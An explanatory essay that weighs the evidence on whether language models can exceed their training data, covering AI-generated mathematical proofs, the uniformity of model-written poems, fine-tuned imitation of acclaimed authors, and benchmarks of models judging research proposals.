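Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ steps by the school method. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. The exponent can't be below 2, because the result has n² entries, and most experts expected the true value to be 2. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). With that exponent, doubling *n* multiplies the work for very large matrices by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method and 4 if the exponent had been 2.

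The proof has two halves. OpenAI had published the first in October, showing that methods with an exponent arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, but without constructing one. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon gave an independent proof that constructs one, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also presented an explicit method.

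The November paper proves by contradiction that no method can do better. A faster method could be used to shrink certain networks, which test whether all the items in a list are different, below a size that they need. OpenAI also produced a Lean version of the proof. That version covers only methods without division, but Maier points out that this makes little difference to the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions. The website Go Check Yourself reports in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) that it independently rebuilt the Lean proof and that two separate checking programs accepted it.

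The result counts against the majority prediction as well as the ceiling prediction. Texts about matrix multiplication often say the exponent is expected to be 2, and texts about unit distances usually favoured the square grid. A program that reproduced the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove the opposite of what the models proved.

### Counterexamples and general proofs

A counterexample can be easier to find than a general proof, because one is enough to disprove a claim. If AI systems mostly found counterexamples, a patient search might explain their success. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several experts thought a proof of Erdős's claim about unit distances would have been mathematically richer than the disproof.

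Later results don't fit this picture. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers pointed out that models could also prove difficult statements. He doubted that they were better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because, given their speed, they would then have produced many more results. Less than two months later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in one day. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), only 78 of these, or 21%, were counterexamples.

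The most famous result, also a general proof, came in November, when Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder calls the hypothesis arguably the best-known open problem in mathematics and reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, have solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

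### Search, tools and checkers

A defender of the stochastic-parrot description could reply that the language model only recombines known techniques, and that repeated search, software tools and proof checkers are mainly responsible for the results. Good evidence supports the claim about known techniques. Scientific American reports that the mathematical tools in the unit distance proof were not new, although their use on this problem seems to have been new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who worked on the companion paper, thinks AI systems have an advantage because they can explore difficult approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed.

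The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the October results. He describes the technique in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) as a trick that replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. The trick appeared, along with two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he considered as far apart as possible. The model may have learned the trick in training or found the papers in a search. Either way, very few texts were enough for it to apply the trick where apparently nobody had before.

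But Sauer also repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. If recombining known techniques can be enough to prove a famous theorem, then saying that a model recombines its training data sets no useful limit on the quality of its output. A defender who gives this reply keeps the description but gives up the strong prediction of a ceiling on quality.

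The reply also overstates what the checker contributes. A checker can reject a wrong proof but can't produce a right one. Suppose a proof has 50 steps, with ten plausible choices at each step and only one that works. A program that chooses at random succeeds once in 10^50 attempts, so in practice even a perfect checker would never be given a correct proof. A model that makes the right choice 90% of the time succeeds about once in 200 attempts, which makes the checker very useful. Real theorems can be proved in more than one way, but the candidates still have to be good enough for a search to succeed.

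OpenAI's October results did not depend on enormous searches either. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of them. Leech and colleagues put the average at three hours of ordinary computing per result, very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, that would allow 50 to 1,000 attempts, far too few for a blind search.

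The defender is right that testing matters a great deal. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and reported results on only about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues counted 3 proofs that OpenAI had already withdrawn and 14 that had needed repairs. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but Maier notes that none of the 3 withdrawn papers, which shared a sign error, had one. A wrong proof can be as fluent as a right one, so the good results are worth little to someone who can't tell which proofs are right.

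## Writing and judgement, where no test can check the answer

A program can check a proof, but it can't establish whether a poem is good or a research plan is worth a year's work. Since checkable rewards don't work for such tasks, developers train models on people's preferences or on grades from other models. Picking the most common answer doesn't help much either. The scarcity and majority predictions might therefore hold better here than in mathematics.

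### A million similar poems

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write more than 1.1 million poems. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had 19 models each write a request for every combination, so that the results would not depend on one wording.

The word "light" appeared in more than 40% of each model's poems, and in 65% of those by the smallest Ministral 3 model. Different models also wrote similar lines. Given the same request for a haiku about prison, an Olmo model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model with "Cold steel walls confine".

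For comparison, Matthews and Hamilton used 1,442 published poems from the Poetry Foundation, counting each word or rhyme once per poem:

| Share of all uses | Models | Published poems |
|---|---|---|
| Most common 1% of words | 46–62% | 25% |
| Most common 1% of rhyming pairs | 31–50% | 12% |

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and a larger collection contains more distinct words, so its top 1% is a longer list that covers more of the text. Published poets are also more inventive than most people who write verse. Matthews and Hamilton don't report how many of the published poems contain "light".

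The models could use a far wider vocabulary than they usually did. Even by the strictest count, each one rhymed at least 3,794 different words across its poems, so a lack of rarer words and rhymes in the training data can't explain the sameness. But the study included no base models, so it can't show when in training the sameness arose. It also did not measure the quality of the poems.

### Why the output varies less than the training data

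A perfect imitator sampling at temperature 1 would write poems as varied as those it learned from. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that models write less varied poems largely because of the people who rate answers for preference training. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and used base models to estimate how probable each answer was as text. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. This fits a well-known finding in psychology that people like familiar text that is easy to process.

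Training on such ratings makes probable answers more probable still. In theory, the best a model can do under this kind of training is:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training)^γ × exp(r/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here r is the answer's real merit, α is how strongly raters prefer typical text, and β is how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. If several answers have equal merit, only the first factor distinguishes them. Raising that factor to the power γ has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, but for whole answers instead of single tokens.

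Suppose a base model knows four equally funny jokes about coffee:

| Joke | Before training | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53% | 79% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 2% |
| D | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |

A slight preference for the familiar can thus make a model tell the same joke nearly every time, even though it can still produce others. Zhang and colleagues show a model that gave the same pun, about a coffee that got mugged, five times out of five.

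They also measured variety at each stage of training in Tulu 3, a family of open models. Their score is 0 if all the answers to a prompt have the same meaning and 100 if they are unrelated. For an ordinary request for a poem, the score fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after preference training.

Another experiment compared models' answers directly with web text. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, and compared the answers with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a dataset of about 900 million web documents. The measure in this table is zero when two distributions are identical:

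| Request | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Name one state | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| List all the states | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| List the states with their probabilities | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The ordinary request gave the worst match to the web frequencies because the models kept choosing the same few states. Asking for probabilities gave a much better match, so the models had learned something close to those frequencies but did not follow them by default. However, RedPajama is only a stand-in for the secret training data, and naming a state is a very simple task.

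*Verbalized Sampling* proposes getting more variety by asking a model for several answers with their probabilities. With this method, the Tulu model's score after preference training rose from 5.3 to about 15. People who compared pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) gave an average of 1.83 with ordinary requests and 3.01 with the new method. The quality of poems stayed about the same, although another language model judged it.

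### What the data contributes

Preference training can only strengthen a model's existing tendencies to repeat certain outputs. The earlier training data therefore largely determines which joke or opening line the model overuses, and post-training affects how much.

Post-training data can also add clichés. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The poem study contains similar hints. Gemma 3 models used the word "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Developers pretrain on much the same public web pages, so those pages alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

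It is less clear how much variety disappears during instruction tuning, which is still imitation. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites a finding that instruction tuning preserves variety and preference training reduces it. In the Tulu models, though, variety had already dropped during instruction tuning. Both results could be right, because *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training by imitation can leave a model's answers too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

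Sameness isn't always a fault. In the first of those studies, post-trained models gave answers with the same meaning every time to between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Variety is more desirable when someone asks for a poem, but someone who asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack should get the same answer every time, as long as it is true.

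### Imitating acclaimed authors

Varied writing can still be bad, so prose quality needs a separate test. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared models with 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Each writer or model had to produce a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood. The instructions described the author's style, specified the passage's content, and included 20 excerpts from the author's books.

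The researchers first gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro only these instructions. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the original passages on which the exercise was based.

Readers compared a human passage with a model's without knowing which was which. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees.

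Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they are. Their figure of 8.16 for the experts' judgement of style may sound like a preference of eight to one, but the experts chose the fine-tuned models' passages 74% of the time, or about three to one. Converting all the odds ratios in the same way gives these shares:

| Readers chose the model's passage | Experts, style | Experts, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
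|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with instructions only | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The researchers checked that no passage repeated text from the books, so copying does not explain the fine-tuned models' success. Fine-tuning also removed many common features of chatbot prose, such as frequent clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions alone and 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

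A lack of good examples can't explain the experts' dislike of the earlier passages. Each prompt contained 20 excerpts by the author, and the models had probably trained on many of the books. But one author's books are a tiny part of a model's training data, and the models still wrote in their usual style. Fine-tuning made the author's books the only examples in the last stage of training. The models did no better with authors who had written more, so the amount of text mattered little.

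Good examples can therefore be enough even when worse ones far outnumber them, if later training singles them out. This supports the majority prediction about what a model writes by default, but not as a limit on what it can write.

However, fine-tuning may have helped partly by undoing the effects of preference training. If so, the mass of mediocre prose in the pretraining data was not the main obstacle. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not fine-tune copies of the model on ordinary novels or give the same excerpts to a base model, either of which could help separate these explanations.

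The experiment provides little evidence about the ceiling prediction. The human writers were imitating Atwood too, so a model that beat them did not necessarily write as well as Atwood. Each fine-tuned model also supplied only one passage, and nobody tested whether the quality would last for a whole chapter.

General readers preferred the models' prose for quality even before fine-tuning. The people who rate answers for preference training are probably more like these readers than like novelists, so post-training may have produced roughly the prose that most people like. Whether to call that prose poor depends partly on whose taste counts. The experts agreed moderately often about the quality of those passages, while general readers agreed little more than they would have by chance.

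*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal. Experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons when the models had only instructions, but preferred the model's passage in 62% after fine-tuning. The study seems to draw on the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation. In a separate blind quiz in The New York Times, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI-written passages.

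### Choosing between research proposals

Judging a research proposal takes a different kind of taste, because the reader has to guess how the work would turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

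The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident in both scores. The model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's choice 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues report that other researchers matched it 77% of the time. Nearly all the other models scored close to 50%, the level expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of agents.

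Scarce training material may be part of the reason. Researchers seldom publish the plans they rejected or their reasons for rejecting them, so the training data probably contains few expert judgements of early proposals. Several of the results suggest other causes, though.

The instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question it was meant to answer, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

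Random guessing would get about 9 of the 18 right, so Fable 5's score of 4 suggests that it was applying a standard the researchers did not share. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models' accuracy on these pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points, an improvement that more examples of good proposals would not necessarily have produced.

Swapping the order of two proposals, which doesn't alter their content, also changed the probability that a model gave to one of them by up to 25 points. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, scoring 48% at the lowest setting and 60% at the highest. Extra reasoning should have made little difference if the model had lacked all relevant knowledge. However, with only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

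The researchers' own judgements were not very reliable. Before the discussions, they agreed only 53% of the time, and the 77% figure applies only to pairs where one of them had a clear and confident preference. They had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or about six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Many safety proposals also concern AI systems that don't exist yet, so researchers' opinions are the only standard available, and a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong.

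Prompt wording can also change a model's verdicts without improving its judgement. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, using experts' verdicts as the standard. The results for Qwen3.5-27B were:

| Prompt | Sound proposals identified | Unsound proposals identified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.9% | 36.5% | 64.2% |
| Aggressive | 30.2% | 92.1% | 61.2% |

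The aggressive prompt made the model much more likely to reject proposals, but no better at telling good ones from bad. Someone who tried only one prompt would find the model far too lenient with the standard prompt or far too harsh with the aggressive one.

### Models that judged as well as experts

Training on expert ratings can improve a model's judgement considerably. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated, and then tested it on new pairs. These are the results for biology, compared with the strongest general-purpose scoring model, which was tested across fields:

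| Scientist's rating | General-purpose model | Model trained on biologists' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 49% | 69% |
| Feasibility | 53% | 62% |
| Probability | 55% | 67% |

The trained models predicted scientists' preferences better than other scientists did. One of them, with only 14 billion parameters, matched expert judgement more closely than any model did on the safety proposals.

A set of well-chosen examples at the end of training made a large difference, as it had with the authors' books. The ratings may have supplied knowledge that was scarce in the pretraining data, or only shown the model which standards scientists apply. Either way, the model learned to predict scientists' opinions of an idea rather than whether it would work.

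Coming up with good ideas seems to be harder for models. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. They then compared the proposals with papers researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models resembled the researchers more in what they read than in what they proposed, and neither newer models nor more background material closed the gap.

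A proposal that matches no human paper might still be a good idea that everyone missed, so the researchers had reviewers assess some of them. *IdeaTaste* reports that reviewers generally rated these proposals as weaker and less likely to succeed. There were exceptions, including one reviewer who rated a real 2026 paper below two proposals written by models and guessed that a model had written the paper too.
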